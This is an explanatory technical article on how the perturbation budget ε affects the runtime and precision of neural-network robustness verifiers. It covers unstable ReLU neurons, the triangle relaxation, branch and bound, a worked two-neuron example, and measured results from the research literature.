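# How the perturbation budget affects the runtime and precision of neural-network verifiers

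## What does a robustness verifier prove, and what does the perturbation budget change?

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network has a given property for every input in a given set. For image classifiers, the best-studied property is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular image alters the class the network assigns to it. The subject grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered very slightly so that the network misclassifies them, often with high confidence. An attack can find such images, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there are none, because a better attack might still find one. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) cites several defences that looked successful when they were published but were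 defeated by later attacks. A proof of robustness covers every attack up to a stated size, including attacks not yet invented.

That size is the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), the most that each input coordinate may change. In an image with brightness values between 0 and 1, a coordinate is one pixel, or one colour channel of a pixel. Typical budgets are around 0.1 for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and between 1/255 and 8/255 for small colour photographs, where 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The person running the verifier chooses ε, which affects both how long the verifier runs and whether it produces a proof.

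### The query and its answers

Let f be a classifier that returns one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Take an input x0 that f correctly assigns to class y. The allowed inputs are all x with

|x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε for every coordinate i.

They form a box around x0 with sides of length 2ε. Papers usually call it an l-infinity ball, after the norm that measures a vector by its largest coordinate. The margin at x is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

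m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), with the maximum over all classes k ≠ y.

The input is robust at budget ε if m(x) > 0 everywhere in the box. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), treats this as an optimisation problem, in which the verifier finds the smallest margin over the box for one rival class at a time and checks whether it is positive. Tjeng and colleagues also require the altered image to be valid, so a fully black pixel can only become brighter. The resulting region is smaller but still a box.

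A verifier cannot try every allowed input. For an MNIST image of 28 by 28 pixels, even checking only the corners of the box would take 2^784 evaluations, and the smallest margin is not always at a corner.

A verifier can return three answers, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) represents as 1, −1 and 0. A 1 means that the verifier has proved robustness, and a −1 means that it has found a counterexample, an input inside the box that the network puts in a different class. A 0 means that the run was inconclusive, because the method either finished without an answer or ran out of time. Timeouts occur even with good tools. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses verification to identify the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, allowed α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, 45 seconds of search per query. In its main experiments on input robustness,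 1% of instances timed out on MNIST and 5% on TaxiNet, a network for steering aircraft along a taxiway.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof for an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness is essential because an unsound "proof" gives no more assurance than a failed attack. Li and colleagues report that every complete method they survey takes time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit resolves only some of its queries, just like an incomplete one, but its user can resolve more of them by extending the limit.

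Incomplete verifiers compute a lower bound on the minimum margin instead of its exact value. If the bound is positive, the input is robust. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the input may be vulnerable or the bound may be too low. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes how complete and incomplete methods are combined in practice. Incomplete methods provide sound lower bounds on the margins, and branch and bound provides completeness by splitting undecided problems into cases.

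In the field's annual competition, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150, according to the results paper, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). When two tools disagreed, the burden of proof was on the tool that claimed a counterexample, because the organisers could check it by running the input through the network. A claimed proof can't be checked as quickly, and the organisers name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

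Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and the winner, α,β-CROWN, 1. Agate's author reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The counts include both false proofs and badly reported counterexamples, so they overstate unsoundness in the strict sense. Still, they show that proving a method correct does not guarantee that its implementation is correct. Rounding is one known cause of wrong answers, and Li and colleagues cite two groups who exploited floating-point errors to fool verifiers that were complete in theory.

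Results from the same competition give a sense of how often a verifier can return "unknown" on a query that a stronger one could decide. An entry named SuperSimple, which its author meant as a baseline, first runs an attack that repeatedly changes the input to reduce the margin. It then computes a lower bound on the margin by propagating linear bounds through the layers, and returns "unknown" if neither step succeeds. Across the 3,373 instances of the main track, not all of them robustness queries, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, close to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Part of the gap in proofs arose because the proposers of several image benchmarks had removed the images that simple bound propagation could already verify. SuperSimple also took part in fewer benchmarks.

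### The critical radius

The box for a smaller budget lies inside the box for a larger one, so a proof of robustness at one ε also holds at every smaller ε, and a counterexample at one ε is also a counterexample at every larger ε. Each correctly classified input therefore has a single critical radius, below which it is robust and above which it is not. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) calls this radius the minimum adversarial distortion and defines it as the radius of the largest l-infinity ball that contains no adversarial example.

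With a complete verifier and unlimited time, one could find the critical radius by repeated halving, raising the budget after a proof and lowering it after a counterexample. With a time limit, the search gives only a range that contains the radius. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for the critical radius on three small MNIST networks and ten images. They first tried twenty budgets between 0.001 and 0.4, then moved inwards from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a query exceeded one hour. Of 798 queries, 285 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample, 3 in an error and 474 in a timeout.

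That proportion is weak evidence about the best verifiers. The search was designed to continue until it hit a timeout, and the solver was a general-purpose one with no built-in attack, so it often failed to find counterexamples that probably existed. But all verifiers with a time limit give the same kind of result, with a largest budget that has a proof, a smallest budget that has a counterexample, and a range between them with no answer.

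The usual summary of results over a test set is the certified fraction, the share of inputs that a verifier proves robust at a given ε. The share of inputs that are truly robust never rises as ε grows. A sound verifier's certified fraction cannot exceed this share, and equals it only when no robust input ends as "unknown". Tjeng and colleagues achieved this equality for one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, finding counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images and proving the rest robust.

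### Pre-activation bounds and unstable neurons

The query is difficult because of a simple function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A neuron in a standard network forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, its bias. The result z is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies an activation function, most often ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU neuron is on in the first case and off in the second.

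If every neuron kept the same state throughout the box, the network would be a linear function plus a constant there. A verifier could then find the minimum margin without search, by moving each coordinate to whichever end of its range lowers the margin. This minimum is the margin at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Verification is difficult only because some neurons may switch state within the box.

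To find out which neurons may switch, a verifier computes pre-activation bounds l ≤ z ≤ u that hold for every input in the box. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on, and if u ≤ 0, it is always off. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can replace it with a linear function without loss, as *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning the bounds leave its state undecided. Instability therefore depends on the bounds as well as the network, and a neuron that never switches inside the box still counts as unstable if the bounds are too loose to show it.

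For a neuron in the first layer the calculation is short. Let its weights be w, its bias b, and let c = w·x0 + b be its pre-activation at the original input. Changing coordinate i by d_i changes z by w_i d_i, and each d_i can take any value between −ε and ε independently of the others. To make z as large as possible, set d_i to ε where the weight is positive and to −ε where it is negative. The reverse choice makes z as small as possible. With S for the sum of the absolute weights, the exact range is

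l = c − εS and u = c + εS.

The neuron is unstable exactly when zero lies strictly inside this range, which happens when εS > |c|. Each first-layer neuron therefore has its own threshold budget, |c|/S. Suppose a neuron reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST image with an average absolute weight of 0.05, so that S is about 39, and its pre-activation c at the original image is 2. It becomes unstable at a budget of about 0.05, because small changes to many pixels can add up to enough to turn the neuron off.

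In later layers, the inputs to a neuron are the outputs of other neurons, each with its own interval. If the verifier treats these intervals as independent, the width of the new interval is the sum of the old widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so any widening in one layer widens the next. The true range of every neuron grows with ε, because a larger box contains the smaller one. The computed interval also overestimates this range, because the outputs of one layer all depend on the same inputs and cannot reach their extremes independently. Only the first layer avoids this overestimate, as Tjeng and colleagues note, because the input coordinates are independent.

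The overestimate can build up with depth. In 2020, Li and colleagues judged that beyond about ten layers it left verifiers based on linear bounds unable to prove anything of interest. Simple linear bounds can still work on deeper networks that were trained using the same kind of bounds. They prove some images robust for such image classifiers with 17 and 19 convolutional layers in the 2026 competition.

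With exact ranges, or with intervals computed as just described, a neuron that is unstable at one budget stays unstable at every larger one. The number of unstable neurons therefore rises in steps as ε passes successive thresholds.

### The triangle relaxation

An unstable neuron needs a substitute that is easier to handle than the ReLU itself. Between l and u the graph of the ReLU is a bent line. It runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced it by the set of all pairs (z, y) that satisfy three linear constraints:

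y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third bounds the output from above by the straight line through the end points (l, 0) and (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). Because the ReLU bends upwards, its graph never rises above this line between them. The constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) and other papers call the triangle relaxation. The substitution is sound because the triangle contains every value the neuron can take. It also contains values the neuron cannot take, so a lower bound on the margin computed from triangles may fall below the true minimum.

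The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a single ReLU with these bounds. Its three corners lie on the graph, so any convex set that contains the graph must contain the whole triangle. Salman and colleagues use this fact to derive a general limit. Methods that relax each activation separately cannot do better than the best such relaxation, whatever algorithm they use. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja and Anderson, 2020) gets past this limit with a tighter relaxation that considers a neuron's inputs jointly, whereas the triangle relaxation uses only their weighted sum.

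How much the triangle adds can be measured in two ways. The first is its area. The base runs from l to 0 and has length |l|, and the height is u, so the area is u|l|/2. The second is the vertical distance between the upper line and the ReLU. To the left of zero the ReLU is 0 and the distance is the height of the line, which rises with z. To the right, subtracting z gives

u(z − l)/(u − l) − z = |l|(u − z)/(u + |l|),

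which falls as z grows and reaches zero at u. The largest error therefore sits at the bend, z = 0, and equals u|l|/(u + |l|).

A triangle's area and its largest vertical error can rank neurons differently. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron with bounds −2 and 18 to one with bounds −4 and 4. The first has the larger triangle, with an area of 18 against 8, but the smaller maximum vertical error, 1.8 against 2.0. At z = 8, where the paper's example places the first neuron, the error is only 1.0. The error a triangle adds to a given proof depends on where in the interval the relaxed problem reaches its worst point, and the interval's width is a poor guide to that error.

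Both measures grow with the budget. For a first-layer neuron, write r = εS for the half-width of its interval. Substituting l = c − r and u = c + r gives, for r > |c|,

largest error = (r² − c²)/(2r) and area = (r² − c²)/2.

At the threshold r = |c|, the largest error and the area are both zero, so the verifier loses almost no precision at a neuron that has only just become unstable. As r increases further, the largest error rises, steeply at first, and approaches r/2, so for large budgets it is nearly proportional to ε. The area grows with the square of ε. In deeper layers, l and u have no such simple formula, but u|l|/(u + |l|) increases whenever u or |l| does, so wider bounds increase the error there too.

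### A network with two hidden neurons

A very small network shows all of this in numbers. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, centred at (0, 0), and two ReLU neurons with pre-activations

z1 = x1 + x2 + 0.4 and z2 = x1 − x2 + 0.8.

The margin is 2.4 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2). At the centre it is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the network classifies the original input correctly.

The absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 2, so neuron 1 ranges from 0.4 − 2ε to 0.4 + 2ε and becomes unstable once ε exceeds 0.2. Neuron 2 ranges from 0.8 − 2ε to 0.8 + 2ε and becomes unstable once ε exceeds 0.4.

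The true minimum of the margin requires the largest possible value of ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). That sum is a convex function, and a convex function over a box is largest at a corner, so here four points are enough (a luxury that larger networks do not offer). At (ε, ε) the sum is (0.4 + 2ε) + 0.8, and at (ε, −ε) it is 0.4 + (0.8 + 2ε). Both come to 1.2 + 2ε, and the other two corners give at most 1.2. The true minimum margin is therefore

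1.2 − 2ε,

which stays positive until ε reaches 0.6. That is the critical radius.

Now replace the unstable neurons by triangles. Both enter the margin with a minus sign, so the lowest relaxed margin uses the upper line of each triangle. For ε between 0.2 and 0.4 only neuron 1 needs one. Its slope is s = (0.4 + 2ε)/(4ε), and the relaxed margin is

2.4 − s(x1 + x2 + 2ε) − (x1 − x2 + 0.8).

The coefficient of x1 is negative and, because s is less than 1, the coefficient of x2 is positive. The minimum lies at x1 = ε, x2 = −ε. There the upper line has the value 2εs = 0.2 + ε, neuron 2 has the value 0.8 + 2ε, and the bound comes to

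2.4 − (0.2 + ε) − (0.8 + 2ε) = 1.4 − 3ε.

When ε is above 0.4, neuron 2 also needs a triangle. The worst point is still the same corner, where z2 is at its upper end and the upper line touches the ReLU, so the formula 1.4 − 3ε holds for every ε of at least 0.2. Below 0.2, both neurons are stable and the bound equals the true minimum.

| ε | Range of z1 | Range of z2 | Unstable neurons | True minimum margin | Relaxed lower bound |
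|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 to 1.2 | 0.0 to 1.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 1.8 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | −0.8 to 1.6 | −0.4 to 2.0 | 2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| 0.7 | −1.0 to 1.8 | −0.6 to 2.2 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

The relaxed bound is positive only for ε below 1.4/3, or about 0.467. Between 0.467 and 0.6, the input is robust, but a verifier that uses only the triangles must return "unknown". Above 0.6, counterexamples exist. For example, with ε = 0.7, the input (0.7, 0) gives z1 = 1.1 and z2 = 1.5, and a margin of −0.2.

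The gap between the two columns is ε − 0.2, all from neuron 1. At the corner (ε, −ε), the true value of ReLU(z1) is 0.4, but the upper line allows 0.2 + ε. When both neurons are on, x2 cancels out of the margin because it raises one pre-activation as much as it lowers the other. The upper line has a slope below 1, which breaks the cancellation, so moving x2 can lower the relaxed margin even where it leaves the true margin unchanged. This is why the bound falls by 3 for each unit of ε, while the true minimum falls by only 2.

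Neuron 2 adds nothing to the gap even after it becomes unstable, but a verifier that works by cases must now consider two unstable neurons instead of one. The number of unstable neurons and the loss of precision both grow with the budget, but not at the same rate.

### Work that depends on the budget and work that does not

Some verifiers settle unstable neurons by splitting into cases, so their work depends on how many neurons are unstable. k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k combinations of on and off. A larger ε mainly makes these verifiers slower. Other verifiers carry bounds through the layers once, so the network's architecture fixes the amount of work. They do the same multiplications and additions whether ε is 0.001 or 0.4. A larger ε changes only the resulting bounds, and its main effect is that more proofs fail.

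Many tools combine the two, starting with bounds that are quick to compute and refining them when they are too loose for a proof. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, timed three analysers that use linear approximations. The running time was practically constant for small networks or small sets of allowed inputs. Once the network or the set was large enough to trigger refinement steps, the time grew roughly exponentially with the size of the set. The inputs in these sets varied in brightness, hue and similar features, which change all the pixels together, so the measured rates may not hold for boxes in which every pixel varies independently.

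## Why does branch and bound take longer at larger budgets?

Branch and bound starts with a lower bound on the margin, such as the one the triangle relaxation gives, and splits the query into cases when that bound is too low for a proof. The running time is the number of cases multiplied by the average time per case, and a larger budget mainly raises the number of cases. More neurons become unstable, the starting bound falls further below the true minimum margin, and the true minimum moves closer to zero. These three changes usually happen together, so a plot of time against ε cannot show how much of a slowdown comes from the unstable neurons.

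### The search step by step

The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems. Each consists of the box and a set of decisions about neurons, for instance that neuron 5 is on and neuron 12 is off. The list begins with a single subproblem that has no decisions, and the verifier repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin over all inputs that agree with its decisions.
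2. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem, because it cannot contain a counterexample.
3. If the bound is zero or negative, look for a counterexample, for example by running the network on the input where the relaxed margin is lowest. If the true margin there is zero or less, stop and report that input.
4. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and put two new subproblems on the list, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.

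When the list is empty, the input is robust. A decision tightens the bound because the neuron is then linear and no longer needs a triangle relaxation. The search must end because, once every unstable neuron has a decision, the whole network is linear on the remaining inputs and a linear program finds the exact minimum.

For networks with only a few inputs, verifiers often cut the input box in half instead. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) splits the input box for controllers and aircraft collision avoidance, but splits on neurons for most image classifiers. In an image classifier with 784 input pixels, halving the range of one pixel would barely change the bound.

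### The two-neuron network at three budgets

The small network from the previous section shows how the search grows. Its pre-activations are z1 = x1 + x2 + 0.4 and z2 = x1 − x2 + 0.8, and its margin is 2.4 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2). For the budgets used here, the triangle relaxation gives a starting bound of 1.4 − 3ε, while the true minimum margin is 1.2 − 2ε.

At ε = 0.45 the starting bound is 0.05. It is positive, so the verifier finishes after one subproblem, even though both neurons are unstable.

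At ε = 0.5 the starting bound is −0.1 and the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits neuron 1. In the case z1 ≥ 0, only neuron 2 still needs a triangle. Its range is −0.2 to 1.8, so its upper line is 0.9(z2 + 0.2), and the relaxed margin becomes

2.4 − z1 − 0.9(z2 + 0.2) = 1.1 − 1.9x1 − 0.1x2.

This is lowest at (0.5, 0.5), where it equals 0.1. When z1 ≤ 0, neuron 1 contributes nothing and the relaxed margin is 1.5 − 0.9x1 + 0.9x2, which is at least 0.6 everywhere in the box. Both bounds are positive, so the search ends after three subproblems, including the original.

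Splitting neuron 2 first is less effective. It settles the case z2 ≤ 0, where the bound is at least 1.0, but the bound stays at −0.1 when z2 ≥ 0. The worst point in that case is the corner (0.5, −0.5), where the upper line of neuron 2 already touched the ReLU, so removing the triangle does not improve the bound there. The verifier must then split neuron 1 as well and needs five subproblems.

At ε = 0.55 the starting bound is −0.25. Splitting neuron 1 raises it only to −0.05 in the case z1 ≥ 0, so the verifier must also split neuron 2. It needs five subproblems whichever neuron it splits first.

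| ε | Unstable neurons | Starting bound | True minimum margin | Share of the gap to close | Subproblems, neuron 1 first | Subproblems, neuron 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.2 | 33% | 3 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 71% | 5 | 5 |

Splitting can raise the bound only as far as the true minimum. At ε = 0.5, the gap between the starting bound and the true minimum is 0.3, and the search has to close 0.1 of it to reach zero. At ε = 0.55, the gap is 0.35 and the search has to close 0.25. As ε approaches the critical radius of 0.6, the share of the gap that must be closed approaches 100%, so the verifier has to remove almost all of the error at the worst points. The growth from one subproblem to five comes from the falling starting bound and the shrinking true margin, since the number of unstable neurons is 2 in every row.

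### Choosing the neuron to split

The difference between three and five subproblems at ε = 0.5 came entirely from the choice of which neuron to split. A branching rule makes this choice by scoring each unstable neuron, usually with a quick estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound.

In the example, both neurons have an interval width of 2.0, so width cannot distinguish them. The largest vertical error of the triangle favours neuron 1, at 0.42 against 0.18. The error at the worst point of the relaxed problem, (0.5, −0.5), separates them completely, because the whole gap of 0.3 comes from neuron 1. Li, Song and Li's 2026 paper on counterexample-guided branching also looks at the error at such a point.

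A widely used rule called BaBSR relies on the intercept of the upper line, which is its height at z = 0. For an unstable ReLU, this height equals the largest vertical error. The rule is quick to compute, but it uses the error at the bend of the ReLU even when the worst point lies elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues use the BaBSR score to pick the neurons whose bounds are most worth tightening.

Poor branching choices add more runtime as the budget grows. If a split improves the bound in neither case, the verifier has replaced one hard subproblem with two equally hard ones, and each useless split can double the remaining work. A larger ε adds unstable neurons, many with small triangles that hardly affect the margin, so an imperfect branching rule has more chances to pick one of these.

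### How verifiers compute the bounds

One way to run the search is to hand it to a general-purpose solver as a mixed-integer linear program. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable neuron a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and describe the neuron's output y by

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

With a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The encoding is therefore exact. Stable neurons don't need a binary variable.

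If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the third constraint requires a ≥ y/u and the fourth requires a ≤ (z − l − y)/|l|. Some a satisfies both when y/u ≤ (z − l − y)/|l|, which rearranges to y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line of the triangle. The solver therefore starts with the bound from the triangle relaxation, and each further node of its search tree is another linear program with some of the variables fixed at 0 or 1. The budget affects the program through the box, the number of 0/1 variables, and the constants l and u, which set the size of each triangle.

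α,β-CROWN avoids the solver. It computes linear bounds by propagating them through the layers, which is much faster than solving a linear program but doesn't by itself account for the decision that z ≤ 0 in a subproblem. The verifier therefore adds the term β·z to the relaxed margin, with a multiplier β ≥ 0. For every input that respects the decision, this term is zero or negative, so the minimum over the whole box is still a valid lower bound for the subproblem. The verifier then adjusts β to make the bound as high as possible. For a decision z ≥ 0 it subtracts the term instead.

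In the case z1 ≤ 0 at ε = 0.5, the relaxed margin was 1.5 − 0.9x1 + 0.9x2, with a minimum of 0.6 over the box. Adding β(x1 + x2 + 0.4) changes the minimum to 0.6 + 0.4β for β up to 0.9, and to 1.5 − 0.6β beyond that. The minimum is highest at β = 0.9, where it is 0.96. A linear program with the constraint z1 ≤ 0 has the same optimal value. The bound improves because the constraint excludes the corner (0.5, −0.5), where z1 is 0.4.

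### The worst case

If a search has to split all U unstable neurons on every branch, it produces 2^U final cases and 2^(U+1) − 1 subproblems in total. Ten more unstable neurons multiply the worst-case number of final cases by 1,024. Zhou and colleagues state this growth as a worst-case lower bound for any exact verifier that treats the two states of each neuron separately.

Real searches can examine far fewer cases than this, because many cases are easy to prove and many combinations of on and off never occur. In the small network, both neurons are off only if z1 + z2 = 2x1 + 1.2 is zero or negative, which requires x1 ≤ −0.6. At ε = 0.5, all such points lie outside the box, so only three of the four combinations occur.

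Still, no known method avoids exponential time on every network. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Zhou and colleagues cite this result from Katz and colleagues' 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early complete verifier. The problem is in NP because, given a list of which ReLUs are on and off, a linear program can quickly check whether a counterexample with those states exists. It is NP-complete because a fast algorithm for it would also yield a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP.

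A short construction shows the hardness. Take a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, written as a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three conditions hold. Let input x_i stand for variable i, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Within a clause, let t be x_i if the clause asks for variable i to be true and 1 − x_i if it asks for it to be false. Define the margin as

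the sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − t1 − t2 − t3), plus the sum over variables of x_i − ReLU(2x_i − 1).

For x_i between 0 and 1, the variable term is the distance from x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1. The margin is zero exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. If the original input is 0.5 in every coordinate, the box at ε = 0.5 contains all assignments, and the input is robust only if none of them satisfies the formula. The verification query is then equivalent to the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

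At any smaller budget, branch and bound needs only one subproblem for the same query. Every x_i stays at least 0.5 − ε away from both 0 and 1, and the triangle relaxation already gives a positive lower bound of at least n(0.5 − ε). Yet the n neurons of the form ReLU(2x_i − 1) are unstable at every budget above zero. A network can therefore have any number of unstable neurons and need no branching until ε reaches a particular value.

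### Measured times on a fixed network

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) varied the budget while keeping the networks fixed. In a binarized network, each activation is 0 or 1, and each weight is −1 or 1, or 0 if training has removed it. These networks have no ReLUs, so the verifier needs no triangle relaxations. It translates the query into a logical formula and uses a satisfiability solver to search for a counterexample. The solver repeatedly assigns a value to a variable, works out the consequences, and records the cause of any contradiction to avoid repeating it.

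The table gives the mean solving time per MNIST image, in milliseconds.

| Network | Training budget | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 71.3 |
| Large | 0.1 | 2.5 | 12.9 | 126.9 |
| Small | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Large | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

The time does not depend on the budget alone. For the networks trained at 0.1, tripling the budget multiplied the time by roughly 180 in the small network and 50 in the large one. For the networks trained at 0.3, it multiplied the time by at most 4. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the time less than doubled for all four networks when the budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255.

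Jia and Rinard suggest that a more robust network lets the solver learn simpler rules, and that such networks often have more zero weights. Zero weights cannot be the whole explanation, because the large MNIST network trained at 0.3 has fewer of them than the one trained at 0.1 (87% against 91%) but is still faster to verify at every budget.

The encoding also links runtime to ε more directly. The networks round each pixel to a multiple of 0.61, which is slightly more than twice the largest budget, so no pixel can take more than two rounded values. A larger budget lets more pixels take both values, and each of these pixels adds an undecided variable for the solver.

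The mean times need some care to interpret because they include both robust and non-robust images. The share of images that the small network trained at 0.1 classifies correctly and robustly falls from 89% at ε = 0.1 to 25% at ε = 0.3, so many of the slower searches ended in a counterexample. A few hard images can also dominate a mean. About one image in 10,000 hit the 120-second limit at ε = 0.3, which alone would account for about 12 milliseconds of the 71-millisecond mean.

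Tjeng and colleagues varied ε on three fixed ReLU networks and found that the number of unstable neurons rose with ε in all of them. In one network, which had been trained for ε = 0.1, the number rose sharply just past 0.102, because training had kept neurons stable only slightly beyond the budget it was meant for.

### Isolating the quality of the bounds

One experiment by Tjeng and colleagues comes close to changing only the bounds. They verified a small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.1, first with pre-activation bounds computed for the actual box and then with bounds computed as if every pixel could take any value from 0 to 1. In the second run, they added the actual box as a constraint after computing the bounds, so the verification problem and its answer stayed the same. The runs differed in the number of unstable neurons and the size of their triangles.

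The mean solving time rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds, and the mean number of nodes in the search tree rose from 1.9 to 650. Loose bounds can therefore slow the search several hundredfold even when the true margin is unchanged. Another run computed the bounds for the actual box but replaced l and u in the encoding with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and u. The mean solving time rose to 133 seconds, and the time spent computing bounds rose from about 3 seconds to more than an hour.

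Tests on artificial networks support the same conclusion. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called VeriStress-GT, most of whose queries are robust by construction. One family uses pairs of neurons with pre-activations w·x + b1 and −w·x + b2 that always sum to 2γ, for some positive γ, so at least one neuron in each pair is always on and outputs at least γ. The correct class's score is the smallest such output across all pairs, and every other class scores zero.

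At the original input, both pre-activations equal γ. If γ is the same for every pair, the margin is smallest at the original input, so its true minimum is γ at every budget. But once ε times the sum of the absolute weights exceeds γ, both neurons are unstable. A relaxation that treats them separately allows both to be off at once, which never happens in the network.

Troxell and colleagues ran five leading verifiers on 14 of these networks, with a limit of 600 seconds each. PyRAT proved all 14 and α,β-CROWN 13, but NeuralSAT proved only 6 and Marabou 2. The fifth, nnenum, did not support this kind of network. These results show that verifiers can run out of time on networks whose true margin does not shrink with the budget, and that the result depends heavily on the tool. They don't show how quickly runtime grows with ε, because the instances also differ in γ and the number of pairs.

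### Isolating the true margin

Another family in VeriStress-GT keeps the size of the box almost constant and moves its edge towards the decision boundary. The networks in this family raise their pre-activations to a power instead of applying a ReLU, which makes the boundary a curved surface that the researchers can locate. They placed each original input 0.02 away from a known point on the boundary and ran α,β-CROWN on five instances per budget, with a 300-second limit.

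| ε | Distance left to the known boundary point | Proofs | Mean time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0150 | 0.0050 | 5 of 5 | 7.9 s |
| 0.0190 | 0.0010 | 4 of 5 | 6.6 s |
| 0.0199 | 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 7.9 s |

The budget grew by only a third, but the remaining distance fell by a factor of 50, and timeouts rose from none to four out of five runs. Successful runs took about as long as before, so the extra difficulty appeared as timeouts rather than a gradual slowdown. Fifteen runs is a small sample, and the only evidence that the inputs in this family are robust is a numerical search that found no crossing of the boundary. The activations are smooth, so the result may not carry over to ReLU networks in the same proportions.

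For ReLU networks, Troxell and colleagues calculated the exact critical radius with a mixed-integer program and set the budget to a chosen fraction of it. At 99.9% of the critical radius, several verifiers reported false counterexamples. The margin was so small that rounding and the tools' numerical tolerances determined the result, so more time does not always help this close to the critical radius. Over all 225 instances, Marabou reported five false counterexamples, NeuralSAT two, nnenum one, and α,β-CROWN and PyRAT none.

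### Does the number of unstable neurons explain the runtime?

The usual evidence that branch and bound takes longer at larger budgets is a comparison by Tjeng and colleagues of five MNIST networks, all at ε = 0.1 and with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. They also recorded how many of the nine rival classes they could rule out before the search. They could rule out a class if its highest possible score was below another class's lowest possible score. All figures except the total number of ReLUs are means per image.

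| Network and training method | ReLUs | Unstable | Rival classes ruled out | Nodes explored | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, trained on attacks | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 87 | 3.7 |
| Small convolutional, trained with linear-program bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Fully connected, trained with semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 0 | 4,641 | 312 |
| Large convolutional, trained with linear-program bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 46 |
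| Small convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 750 | 136 |

They conclude that time depends more on the number of unstable neurons and the number of rival classes not yet ruled out than on the total number of neurons. The table supports this. The slowest network is one of the smallest, and two networks with identical architectures differ almost fortyfold in time. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation with time is 0.6 for the number of unstable neurons, about zero for the total number of neurons and −0.7 for the number of rival classes ruled out. With only five networks, these correlations are rough, and they are no reason to favour the unstable neurons over the rival classes as an explanation.

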